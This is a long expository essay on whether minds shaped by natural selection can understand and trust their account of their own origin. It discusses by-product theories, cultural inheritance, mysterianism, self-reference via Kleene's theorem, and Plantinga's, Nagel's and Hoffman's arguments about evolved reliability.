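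### Mathematics as a by-product

Wright argued that a useful power brings other powers with it, some of which have never been useful to anyone. Many animals feed by suction, for example, but no one says that they have a faculty prepared in advance for inventing the pump. Wallace himself had written that some birds with little song of their own learn to sing much better when they hear other species in captivity. On this view, mathematics uses the abilities a forager needs for talking and planning, but with more persistence and better training. Darwin similarly suggests in *The Descent of Man* that abstraction and self-consciousness may be "incidental results" of other advanced faculties, which in turn owe much to the long use of language.

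A century later the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made by-products a general theme. Gould and Lewontin (1979) took their example from St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Wherever two of these arches meet at right angles, they inevitably leave a tapering triangular space called a *spandrel*. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's fit so well that a visitor might suppose the arches were built to hold them. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould says that most of what the human brain does is probably a by-product too. In his account, the brain grew large for a few reasons that mattered in Africa, and a computer that complex can do many things it wasn't selected to do.

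Gould suggested that language was also a side effect of a large brain, but his critics have the stronger argument. A contributor to The New York Review of Books replied that organs with many precisely arranged parts are astronomically unlikely to arise by accident. In *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, Dennett grants for the sake of argument that the brain first grew for other reasons, but selection would still have had to shape the new tissue to handle grammar. The by-product explanation works for mathematics because mathematics requires no organ of its own if reasoning and language are already in place.

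Pinker proposes that people reuse ideas about objects, places and forces to think about abstract subjects. The habit shows in speech, where prices *rise* and one argument is *stronger* than another. *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* (2023) similarly derives calculus from the reasoning that people once used for lunar calendars and food cycles. Neither account explains in detail how a mind gets from tracking game to proving theorems, but reading is good evidence that minds can make such leaps. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people's ancestors were illiterate, so selection cannot have built brains for it. Yet children from those families learn to read as well as any others.

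Wallace could say that a far-sighted designer would arrange exactly this. But if a designer had prepared the brain for mathematics, we would expect people to be better at it. A child recognises her grandmother in a crowd without effort, yet needs years of lessons before she can multiply 4,827 by 396 on paper, a far simpler computation that a cheap calculator does at once. We would expect this difficulty if people do mathematics with brain machinery that selection shaped for other work.

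### Knowledge that no one could have invented alone

Pinker's hunters reason brilliantly, but some of what they know came from earlier generations. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that this inheritance matters more than individual cleverness. In 1846 Sir John Franklin's expedition, the best-equipped Britain had ever sent to polar regions, became trapped in the ice off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When the food ran short the men tried to walk out, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and spent two winters learning from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and his crew survived.

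Franklin's men had no local tradition to draw on, but even people who have one can lose it. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of Greenland killed the older members who knew most. For about forty years the survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered these things but couldn't work out how to make them. They took them up again as soon as other Inuit arrived in about 1862.

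In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and learning programs build virtual artefacts. They found that human reasoning contributed a lot to new designs, but that groups built more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large, partly connected and able to learn from one another easily.

Culture can also accumulate competence without comprehension, since much of what it passes on works without anyone understanding it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and is made safe by long leaching and toasting. A cook who shortened the process might notice nothing wrong, because doses too small to taste do harm only over years. The tradition therefore protects her family only if she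 follows it even when some steps seem unnecessary. Dennett remarks that one of language's most valuable features is that it can pass information through people who don't really understand what they are repeating.

Culture also accumulates tools for understanding. Written numbers, maps and diagrams help people keep track of a problem while they think about it, and schools pass these tools on. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a view on which a mind much like a chimpanzee's needed only small changes in tolerance, attention, self-control and working memory before surroundings built by other people could produce most of the remaining difference from a human mind. If that is even roughly right, Wallace was wrong about the source of the difference between the forager and the mathematician, which Wright had already attributed to "the external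 inheritances of civilization".

### What Darwin had to inherit

Darwin's discovery fits this pattern. He sailed on the *Beagle* in 1831 with the first volume of Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, which explained mountains and valleys by causes still at work, acting over immense periods. Small differences in survival need that much time to add up. In a letter of April 1869, Darwin wrote that younger geologists had no idea what a revolution Lyell had brought about. He also relied on Georges Cuvier's proof that species had died out, on the Linnaean classification, which arranged species in groups within groups as a family tree would, and on the knowledge of many pigeon fanciers. In the Galápagos he collected birds without realising that they belonged to distinct species found nowhere else. The ornithologist John Gould told him so in London in 1837.

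In 1838, Darwin read Thomas Malthus on population. Malthus pointed out that a population with enough food could double every 25 years. At that rate, one couple would have about two trillion descendants alive after a thousand years, so most potential descendants are never born or die early. Wright considered this doctrine the original source of the theory for both Darwin and Wallace. Both had also puzzled over how species are distributed among islands, and Wallace's 1855 essay discusses the Galápagos in particular. They reached the same idea independently from a very similar intellectual inheritance, which suggests that this inheritance contributed much to the discovery.

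Inherited ideas don't fully explain Darwin's discovery. Thousands of people had read Malthus and Lyell, and Lyell resisted Darwin's conclusion for years. Some of what Darwin inherited was also wrong. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the earth's crust had been solid for only about 100 million years, while Darwin had allowed 300 million for the erosion of a single English valley. Darwin called this "one of my sorest troubles". The problem was resolved only after his death, when the discovery of radioactivity led to far greater estimates of the earth's age.

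Many people worked out the explanation over centuries, so selection only had to produce minds that could add to what others had learned.

### How much humans now know about their origin

Dawkins wrote that intelligent life comes of age when it works out the reason for its own existence. Humans have done this unevenly across the four grades of understanding. They know what process produced them and understand it far better than Darwin did. Biologists worked out the mathematics of selection in the 1920s and 1930s, and the structure of DNA, published in 1953, showed what organisms copy when they reproduce.

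Humans are less good at explaining their own traits. Most mammals stop digesting milk sugar after weaning, but many people can digest it as adults. Geneticists have found the mutations responsible, and different ones became common in Europe, East Africa and Arabia, all among people who kept dairy animals. The explanation that selection favored these mutations because people drank milk is among the most convincing for any human trait. By contrast, the brain roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and Pinker disagrees with Boyd and colleagues about the main advantage it gave.

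Gene editing is one way to redirect human evolution. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison for the work. Nobody has repeated natural evolution from the beginning.

The largest gap in the explanation is how life began. Natural selection requires things that copy themselves with inheritable differences, so it can't explain the first such thing. Many researchers think that RNA, a relative of DNA, came before both DNA and proteins, because an RNA molecule can carry a sequence and also speed up chemical reactions. Researchers have made RNA's building blocks from simple compounds, and have evolved RNA molecules in the laboratory that copy other RNA. But no one has started with simple chemicals, under conditions like those of the early earth, and produced a system that keeps copying itself and evolving.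 This gap doesn't undermine the account of human descent from early cells, which doesn't depend on how those cells arose.

Wallace named another gap, the origin of consciousness. He quoted the physicist John Tyndall, who in 1868 called the step from the physics of the brain to conscious experience "unthinkable". Tyndall said we lack "the intellectual organ" for it, and apparently even the beginnings of one, which is a stronger claim than that no one has found the explanation.

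### Whether evolved minds have permanent blind spots

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn turned Tyndall's remark into a theory. A mind is *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, can't grasp what an electron is. McGinn believes that some ordinary natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that human beings are closed to it. Introspection shows us our experiences and the senses show us the brain, but neither shows us how the two are linked. He thinks we can't infer the link from what we observe in the brain either, because such reasoning will only lead to more physical properties.

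The linguist Noam Chomsky argues more generally that some questions are beyond human understanding. A rat can learn some mazes, but he thinks no rat could learn one whose solution depends on prime numbers. The human mind is also a biological organ, and in his view the structure that lets it do some things quickly must prevent it from doing others, just as the genes that make an embryo grow arms keep it from growing wings. He therefore separates *problems*, which we may solve, from *mysteries*, which we never will.

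Chomsky's favourite evidence is Newton. Before Newton, natural philosophers expected to explain the world as a machine whose parts push one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without a push, which Newton himself considered absurd. Chomsky's *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) opens with David Hume's judgement that Newton seemed to lift the veil from nature but also exposed "the imperfections of the mechanical philosophy". In an essay on chomsky.info, Chomsky describes such features of the material world as real but "inconceivable to us".

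The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) objects that the obstacle was temporary. In Einstein's theory of 1915, matter bends the space and time around it, and the effects spread at the speed of light, so nothing acts at a distance. Chomsky can answer that nobody can picture curved spacetime either, but that is a limit on what people can picture. Physicists can still use Einstein's theory to explain, without picturing curved spacetime, why clocks on satellites run at a different rate from clocks on the ground.

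Experimental evidence supports Chomsky's premise about structure but also shows its limits. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* mentions Moro's finding that some languages are impossible for the brain. In an experiment published in 2003, German speakers learned real rules of Italian and Japanese along with invented ones, such as always putting the negative word after the third word of a sentence. No human language counts words like that. Activity in a part of the brain that deals with grammar increased as the volunteers improved at the real rules, but not as they improved at the invented ones. They still learned the invented rules, apparently as puzzles, so a limit on one mental faculty need not be a limit on the person.

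McGinn's argument is weak where it claims that reasoning about the brain can only yield more concepts of the same kind. Physicists invented the concept of an electron to explain what they saw, not by looking at things that resemble electrons. A mailing-list post, *Chomsky & Penrose on the Explicable and Inexplicable*, accepts that nobody can explain why some brain functions come with feeling, but attributes this to the nature of functional explanation rather than to the human mind. If that is right, a cleverer species couldn't explain it either, and our failure is not evidence about how we evolved.

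David Deutsch holds that there are no such blind spots. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people *universal explainers*. He thinks a creature that can create new explanations, criticise them and build new concepts out of old ones has no further kind of ability to acquire. He compares the jump to this kind of mind with the jump from Roman numerals, which run out of symbols, to ten digits whose value depends on their position, which can express any whole number. Another mind might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up the difference with writing and computers. He also thinks that believing in a part of nature closed to explanation is no better than believing in the supernatural.

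Part of this argument rests on Turing's proof that one machine, with enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other can. A patient person with enough paper could do the same. But someone can carry out the steps of an explanation without understanding it, as Searle's clerk shows, and finding an explanation is a further ability. Deutsch admits that nobody knows how people create explanations, so it is hard to see how he can be sure that this ability has no bounds. Even if people can understand an explanation in principle, one that takes a million years to read is out of reach in practice unless someone finds concepts that shorten it. People have often found such concepts, but no theorem guarantees that they always will.

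History doesn't settle whether people can explain consciousness. McGinn can cite many centuries of failure, but natural selection had eluded everyone for just as long when Darwin thought of it. The dispute matters less for the question of origins than it may seem, because people can clearly understand natural selection. If McGinn is right, people can learn how their brains evolved but will never know why having a brain feels like anything.

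### How a program can use its own description

A mind does not need a complete description of itself to understand how it arose. Some people argue that no mind could contain such a description, because the description would be part of the mind and so would have to include a description of itself, and so on for ever.

The regress looks inescapable, but programmers escape it as a party trick. Consider this instruction:

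Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

If you obey this instruction, you write out all of it, including the quotation marks. It contains a description of about half of itself, not a complete copy, and the described half is the procedure for producing the rest. A program that prints its own text in this way is called a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

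A program can do more with its text than print it. The following line in the programming language Python works out its own complete text and counts the characters:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

It correctly prints 51. The quoted part serves once as instructions for building the text and once as material to put into it.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this is always possible. Take any computation *Q* that needs the text of some program *p* and another input *y*. *Q* might count characters, look for mistakes or suggest improvements. Kleene's *recursion theorem* says that there is a program *e* that does to its own text whatever *Q* would do to it, so that

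*e* run on *y* gives *Q*(*e*, *y*).

To build it, let fix(*p*) be the program that takes an input *y* and runs *p* on the pair (*p*, *y*). Producing fix(*p*) from *p* only requires editing text. Let *d* be the program that takes a pair (*p*, *y*) and computes *Q*(fix(*p*), *y*), and let *e* be fix(*d*). Running *e* on *y* then means running *d* on (*d*, *y*), by the definition of fix. This computes *Q*(fix(*d*), *y*), which is *Q*(*e*, *y*) because *e* is fix(*d*).

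Cells use their DNA in the same two ways. A cell uses it as instructions for making proteins, and when the cell divides, it copies the DNA letter by letter, whatever the letters mean. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s that a self-reproducing machine could use a description in these two ways, a few years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Having a complete description does not bring complete self-knowledge. Suppose someone offers a program that can predict whether any given program will answer yes or no. By Kleene's theorem, we can write a program that obtains its own text, asks the predictor what it will answer, and then answers the opposite. The predictor is wrong about that program, so no predictor is right about them all. (Roger Penrose has used Gödel's theorem, a close relative of this result, to argue that mathematical insight is not computation.)

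The theorem shows that self-describing programs exist, which refutes the claim that complete self-description is a contradiction. But it doesn't give an existing program access to its own text, and a human brain, with roughly a hundred trillion connections, certainly has no such access. A person who wants to know how brains are wired has to study them from outside, as an anatomist does.

### What an observer cannot measure about itself

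The text of a program stays the same while the program runs, but its state changes at every step. The Python line can count its own characters without recording what is in the computer's memory at that instant. But Breuer (1995) proves in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system develops by chance or by strict law.

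A box with two switches gives a simple example of the difficulty. Each switch is either up or down, so the box has four possible states. One switch is the observer's memory, where it records its results. When the memory is up, the other switch could be up or down, and the observer can't tell which from its memory alone. The observer could rig the box so that its memory always copies the other switch, but the record would be right only because the rigging rules out two of the four states. Someone outside the box with a separate notebook can tell all four apart.

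Breuer's theorem thus rules out only a perfect reading of one's own whole present state. An observer can still know a great deal about itself, including its temperature, its habits and the laws it obeys, and other people can still study its brain with instruments. How one arose is a question about the past, and answering it doesn't require a perfect reading of one's own brain. Human beings discovered their origin by studying fossils, pigeons and one another, so the limit hardly affects them.

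### A short process with a long product

The rule for gradient descent is far shorter than the weights it produces. In nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, about 300 lines of code define a language model and about 300 more train it. A student can understand all of it in a few days. Running it on a large collection of web text produces a model with 124 million weights, comparable to the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Printed at 500 to a page, the weights would fill about 250,000 pages, and nobody could tell from reading them what the model would write.

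The code is short because it only specifies how to change a weight, and the same few lines apply to every weight at every step. The complexity comes from running the rule an enormous number of times and from the training text. The text contains about nine billion words and pieces of words and takes up far more space than the weights, so a recipe for reproducing the exact weights, which must include the text, is longer than the weights themselves.

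AlphaZero, the chess program that learned by playing against itself, had no such collection. Its weights follow from the rules of chess, a training program and the random numbers that program used, all of which could come from a short piece of code. In that sense its millions of weights have a short and complete description, but you couldn't learn from it why AlphaZero sacrificed a knight. You would have to run the code and then study the trained program to find that out.

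Natural selection is like nanoGPT in this respect. The rule can be stated in a few sentences, and everything that happened to an organism's ancestors corresponds to the training text. The human genome has about three billion letters, and nobody can derive any of them from the rule alone. Nearly all the record of which mutations occurred, who died and who had children is lost, so a species can understand the process that made it and still be unable to explain many of its own traits.

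In his essay, for example, Wallace listed human hairlessness, along with the brain, as something selection could not have produced. He argued that people all over the world plainly miss the fur, because they cover their backs against cold and rain. Wright replied that the loss might have accompanied some useful change, and that a lack of evidence either way did not entitle Wallace to an "occult cause". Biologists have since suggested that bare skin keeps a running animal cool, harbours fewer parasites, or attracted mates, but they have not settled which explanation is right.

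## Whether a selected mind can trust its account of its origin

Darwin saw that his theory might give people a reason to distrust their own minds. The philosopher William Graham had argued in *The Creed of Science* (1881) that the laws of nature imply a purpose. Darwin disagreed in a letter to Graham on 3 July 1881, but admitted to an "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. This conviction was always followed by a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind developed from the minds of lower animals were "at all trustworthy". He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind, if a monkey has any.

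Graham replied before 5 August 1881 that he could not see the force of this. He could think of many arguments against human intuitions, but evolution did not seem to strengthen any of them. He pointed out that our powers of reasoning also developed from those of animals, and that surely nobody distrusts reasoning for that reason.

Darwin doubted some of the human mind's convictions, but probably not its account of its own origin. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, follows the doubt through Darwin's letters and autobiography and finds that it always concerns God, purpose or similar questions that people answer by intuition. In 1860 Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray, about such questions, that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton. In August 1881 he wrote to the civil servant Thomas Farrer that he had little faith in human intuitions because the mind developed,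 "as I cannot doubt", from a mind like an animal's. He could hardly have written "as I cannot doubt" if he thought the doubt extended to evolution.

### Plantinga's argument

Alvin Plantinga extends the doubt to everything. He first published the argument in 1991, and Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, gives a later version, which has four premises:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
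2. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees that this is so, has a reason to stop believing that their mind is reliable.
3. Nothing can remove that reason.
4. It is equally a reason to give up every belief their mind has produced, including naturalism and evolution.

Plantinga concludes that nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept naturalism and evolution together. He doesn't object to evolution itself, since he thinks God could have guided it to produce reliable minds. He calls a mind reliable if its beliefs are mostly true, and in his calculations he requires at least three quarters of them to be true.

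The first premise starts from the fact that selection acts on what animals do. The philosopher Patricia Churchland had written that a nervous system's main job is to get the body where it should be in order to survive, and that "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost." Plantinga asks us to imagine creatures much like us on another planet and consider how their beliefs might relate to their behaviour. Their beliefs might not cause behaviour at all. Or a belief might cause behaviour through its electrical and chemical properties, while what the belief is about makes no difference. The philosopher Fred Dretske compared this to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass, which the sound would do whatever the words meant. Plantinga argues that in either case selection could not favour true beliefs over false ones.

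Plantinga argues that even if creatures act on the content of their beliefs and this helps them survive, as common sense suggests, the beliefs could still be false, because actions also depend on desires. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a tiger. Paul might want to stroke it and believe that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Or he might like the idea of being eaten, but run off to look for a better tiger because he thinks this one is unlikely to eat him. Plantinga adds that nearly all of Paul's beliefs could be false at once if he thought every plant and animal was a witch. He would falsely believe that the tiger was a dangerous witch, but he would still run.

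Plantinga puts rough numbers on these possibilities, although he calls the idea of a real calculation "laughable". He gives a probability of 0.7 to the content of beliefs having no effect on behaviour, in which case the chance of reliable minds is about 0.2. In the remaining 0.3, the chance is about 0.9. The total is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

If the two possibilities are equally likely, the total is 0.55. Plantinga mentions this figure in a note and says that such changes do not significantly alter the result, but 0.55 is above one half, his upper limit for "low".

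Plantinga supports the second premise with the example of a thermometer. Suppose you learn that yours came from a factory whose owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of them unreliable. You don't know how many, so you can't say how likely yours is to work, but you would no longer trust its reading without other evidence of the temperature. The third premise rests on the difficulty of testing a mind without using it. Someone who had their mind tested at a laboratory would have to trust their own eyes and memory to learn the result. Plantinga quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who remarked that when a man's honesty is in question, "it would be ridiculous to refer to the man's own word".

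### A thousand independent beliefs

Many materialists would object that a belief's content cannot fail to affect behavior in the way Plantinga describes, because having a certain belief is being in a certain brain state. Plantinga answers that the brain state causes the same movements whether the belief is true or false. He argues that a belief's being adaptive is therefore no evidence for or against its truth, and that we should give it a probability of one half of being true.

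If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, the number of true ones will be around 500, typically within about 16 either way. The probability that at least 750 are true is

[C(1000, 750) + C(1000, 751) + … + C(1000, 1000)] / 2¹⁰⁰⁰,

where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing which *k* beliefs are true. This comes to about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹, which agrees with Plantinga's figure of less than 10⁻⁵⁸. With only 100 beliefs, the probability that at least 75 are true is about three in ten million.

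These tiny probabilities depend on the beliefs being independent, which real beliefs are not. Someone who sees well is likely to be right about the cup, the table and the door. Suppose the 1,000 beliefs come in equal numbers from ten faculties, such as sight and memory, and each faculty independently has an even chance of getting everything right or everything wrong. Any single belief is still as likely to be false as true, but at least three quarters of the beliefs are true when at least eight faculties get everything right, which has a probability of 56/1,024, or about 5 per cent. If the beliefs are either all true or all false, with an even chance of each, the probability is 50 per cent.

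Assuming independence can also produce the opposite result. If each of 1,000 independent beliefs has a probability of 0.8 of being true, the probability that at least 750 are true is more than 99.9 per cent. The assumption turns a moderate claim about one belief into near certainty about the collection, whether the claim favours truth or falsehood.

The philosophers Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, point out that multiplying probabilities can make any good theory look bad. A theory that gives each of 500 independent facts a probability of 0.99 gives all of them together a probability of less than 1 per cent. They think a mind's reliability has to be stated subject by subject, because people judge some things well and others badly, and that the resulting long list will be improbable on almost any theory. Plantinga's argument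 depends on whether one half is the right probability for a single belief being true.

### Whether truth affects survival

*Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* (Boudry and Vlerick, 2014) gives an example in which the truth of a belief matters to selection. An early human believes that a mushroom is safe and eats it. Plantinga is right that the same brain state would have made him eat it even if the belief were false. But if the mushroom is poisonous, eating it kills him, so whether the brain state is adaptive depends on whether the mushroom is safe. People whose brains produce this belief mostly when the mushroom is safe will leave more descendants.

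Fitelson and Sober illustrate the same mistake with a barometer. Once we know that a storm is coming, a low reading is no further evidence of rain. That doesn't mean low readings and rain are unconnected. Similarly, once we know that a set of beliefs leads to adaptive behaviour, whether the beliefs are true may make no further difference to whether they evolve. True beliefs can still be more likely to evolve, because they are more likely to lead to adaptive behaviour.

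Another difficulty with Paul's strange desires is that selection can only choose among variants that actually occur. Fitelson and Sober note that zebras don't shoot lions with machine guns, though doing so might work better than running away. Plantinga shows that we can imagine a brain that pairs each false belief with a desire that cancels the error, but not that any of our ancestors had one. Such a brain would also need a new false belief and a matching desire for each new danger.

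The example of Paul's witches avoids this problem because all his beliefs contain the same mistake. But he still knows where the witch is, how fast it runs and whether it has eaten lately. Apart from the witchcraft, most of his beliefs are correct. If Darwin had made the same mistake, he could still have discovered that living things descend from slightly different ancestors, though he would have believed they were all witches.

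Plantinga's better example is religion. Religious belief is nearly universal, and naturalists must consider it false. If it also helped people survive, as many naturalists think, they must accept that selection can favour widespread error on at least one subject.

Plantinga's calculation depends mostly on the possibility that content has no effect on behaviour. Boudry and Vlerick argue that this possibility treats the content of a belief as a label that could be stuck on any brain state. If you swap the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator, it still works, but the key marked 4 now enters a 3. What a key means depends on its place in the machine. Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, applies this to beliefs. If a state, together with a strong desire for water, typically makes people walk five miles south, it is probably the belief that there is water five miles to the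 south, and very unlikely to be the belief that the water is to the north. Selection for finding water would therefore favour true beliefs about where water is, even if content caused nothing. Contrived exceptions exist, such as a creature whose internal compass is reversed, but Plantinga would have to show that they are common.

He also observes that many organisms flee from danger and find food without having beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick agree, but compare beliefs to wings. Most animals do well without wings, yet a bird whose ancestors came to depend on flying does badly if its wings don't work. Similarly, once animals act on beliefs, false ones harm them.

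Dennett rejects the first premise for a similar reason. Hearts are reliable pumps, and eyes are reliable sources of information about distant things, because animals with poor ones left fewer offspring. The argument is not circular, because people have tested the senses independently of it, measuring the sharpness of an eagle's sight and an owl's hearing with instruments. Dennett and the psychologist Ryan McKay wrote in 2009 that survival is selection's only hard currency, but that "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

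All this supports beliefs about tigers and mushrooms better than beliefs about the history of life. Plantinga points out that almost nobody needs to prove Gödel's theorems in order to survive. Our ancestors didn't need the theory of evolution to survive either, so anyone who trusts it must explain how minds that selection fitted for everyday problems could reason so far beyond them.

### Tools that correct their makers' errors

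Dennett explains this with the straightedge, a tool for drawing straight lines. A toolmaker needs an existing straightedge to make a new one, and an earlier toolmaker made the existing one, but the series doesn't go back forever. It began with crude straightedges, and over time people made much better ones.

Machinists can make flat metal plates without having a flat one to start with, which shows how accuracy can come from inaccurate tools. They take three rough plates, press them together in pairs and scrape away the high spots. Two plates can fit perfectly without being flat if one bulges where the other is hollow, but three plates can't all fit one another this way. Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for how much each plate bulges, with a hollow counting as negative. A perfect fit between every pair requires *a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0 and *a* + *c* = 0, which is possible only if all three are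 zero. Machinists also turn the plates to catch twists.

Dennett thinks science has corrected hundreds of imperfections in our animal equipment. Boudry and Vlerick use the term *foundationalist fallacy* for the assumption that a slightly shaky foundation must bring down everything built on it. Evolutionary theory relies on fossils, microscopes, statistics and many people looking for one another's mistakes. Most of us tend to think that species have fixed essences and that complicated structures have purposes. The theory contradicts these intuitions, so it is hard to explain as a product of our instincts.

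Plantinga objects that this reasoning is circular, because scientists use their minds to judge whether a correction is an improvement. Checking would achieve nothing if every judgement were no better than a coin toss, but judgements don't have to be very reliable to begin with. If each check is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority verdict of 101 independent checks is right about 98 per cent of the time. Repetition doesn't help if all the checks share the same flaw, which is why instruments and critics with different weaknesses are valuable. The scientific reply therefore depends on first showing that selection gave us minds that judge better than chance, as the examples of the mushroom and the barometer suggest it did.

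Fitelson and Sober also deny that a low probability would be enough to undermine our trust. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a well-shuffled pack is 1 in 52, but if you draw it, you don't conclude that something was wrong with the pack, because you have other evidence that it was ordinary. People may likewise have other grounds for thinking that they reason well. Even if they had to give up the claim that 90 per cent of their beliefs are true, they could still hold that at least half are.

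Plantinga (2003), in *Probability and defeaters*, admits that Fitelson and Sober found an error in his preliminary argument that naturalism and evolution are probably not both true. He says the error does not affect his main argument. He can answer the claim that we have other grounds for trusting our minds by repeating that those grounds come from the minds in question.

Fitelson and Sober answer that nobody, not even a theist, can defend reason against a doubt about everything. Someone who trusts their mind because God would not deceive them has used that mind to reach this conclusion. Plantinga would say that the theist, unlike the naturalist, has no particular reason to start doubting. But the naturalist has such a reason only if the first premise is true, and the case for it looks weak.

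### Nagel's argument that evolution cannot vindicate reason

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel does not believe in God, but he too thinks that Darwinism undermines trust in reason. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argues that even if selection were certain to produce good reasoners, we could not base our trust in our reasoning on that fact.

Nagel accepts the evolutionary defence of the senses. If accurate eyesight helped our ancestors survive, we can infer that ours is fairly accurate. But this inference uses reason, so a similar defence of reason would rely on the very thing it was meant to support. Nagel writes that any evolutionary account of reason "presupposes reason's validity and cannot confirm it without circularity" (quoted by Peter Godfrey-Smith in the London Review of Books). He concludes that nature must contain some tendency to produce minds that can grasp the truth, in addition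 to the laws that physicists and biologists now recognise.

Godfrey-Smith agrees that evolution gives us no grounds for trusting our reasoning, but he doesn't see why it should. Evidence that selection had made him a good reasoner would concern the distant past and a process with a lot of chance in it. He could better judge how well he reasons now by looking at the results, such as whether bridges built using mathematics stay up. He would still need to check the results under Nagel's alternative, in which the universe had been tending towards reliable minds for billions of years, because something could have gone wrong along the way. Only a guarantee like the one Descartes expected from God would make checking unnecessary.

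We also need reason to judge what a standing bridge proves, as Nagel could point out. But every argument relies on reason, including Nagel's, and would do so even if humans had not evolved. This reliance is therefore not evidence against Darwin's explanation of where reason came from.

A biologist's review, *Questions about NeoDarwinism* (2016), accepts that selection does not make the rules of logic valid. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, whether or not any animal benefits from thinking so. But the review disputes Nagel's claim that other animals live in a world of mere appearances. Baboons, which live in troops of about eighty, infer every member's rank and maternal relatives from the encounters they see and hear. A baboon that mistakes its own rank can be severely beaten. Selection can therefore favour the ability to infer facts that no animal observes directly, which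 is a step towards science.

Nagel also requires a good explanation of consciousness and reason to show that they were likely to arise. Sober's point about the seven of diamonds applies here too. An improbable outcome can have an ordinary cause, and a theory can be true even if it makes our existence a matter of luck.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Nagel and Dennett both think that selection gave us fairly accurate senses. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman disagrees. He compares perception to a computer screen, where a blue icon helps you open a file although nothing inside the machine is blue. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a paper by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, supports this view with a theorem.

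In their model, an animal has to choose between things it can't identify for certain. Their example has three kinds of food and two possible sensations.

| Food | How common it is | Value to the animal | Chance it causes sensation 1 | Chance it causes sensation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

An animal that follows the *Truth* strategy works out which food most probably caused each sensation, then chooses the sensation whose most probable food is worth more. Sensation 1 comes from foods A, B and C with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, so the animal judges that B caused it. For sensation 2 the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so it judges that C caused it. Since B is worth more than C, the animal chooses sensation 1.

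The *Fitness-only* strategy averages over all the foods that could have caused each sensation. Sensation 1 is worth

1/13 × 20 + 9/13 × 4 + 3/13 × 3 = 5,

and sensation 2 is worth

1/5 × 20 + 1/5 × 4 + 3/5 × 3 = 6.6.

The animal therefore chooses sensation 2, does better and leaves more offspring. If the two types compete, the Truth type dies out.

The theorem generalises this to *n* possible sensations. Taken over all possible values and all possible frequencies of the states of the world, Prakash and colleagues prove that the probability that Fitness-only drives out Truth is at least

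(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1).

Fitness-only picks the highest average by definition, so Truth can never choose better. Truth avoids losing only when both strategies have the same favourite. Prakash and colleagues put the probability of this at 2/(*n* − 1), so the probability that Truth loses is one third for four sensations and 98 per cent for a hundred.

The name of the theorem is misleading, however. To get the figure of 6.6, an animal must take account of the one-in-five chance that sensation 2 comes from A. That is accurate information about the world, and the Truth strategy discards it. Someone who wanted only to know the truth, and who believed "probably C, but perhaps A", would also choose sensation 2. Similarly, a doctor who sees a rash that is probably harmless but has a one-in-five chance of being meningitis orders a test because she takes both possibilities into account. The theorem shows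 that it is a bad policy to act on a single best guess and ignore the alternatives.

Counting over all possible values also exaggerates how often the two strategies disagree. They would always agree if each sensation could come from only one state of the world, and they would usually agree if the states behind a sensation were worth similar amounts. The no-free-lunch theorem relied on a similar average, in which neighbouring candidates had unrelated scores. In nature, a small change in the amount of water usually changes its value to an animal only slightly. Prakash and colleagues point out that value often peaks at a middle amount, since an animal can die of thirst or drown, but value can still change gradually on either side of the peak.

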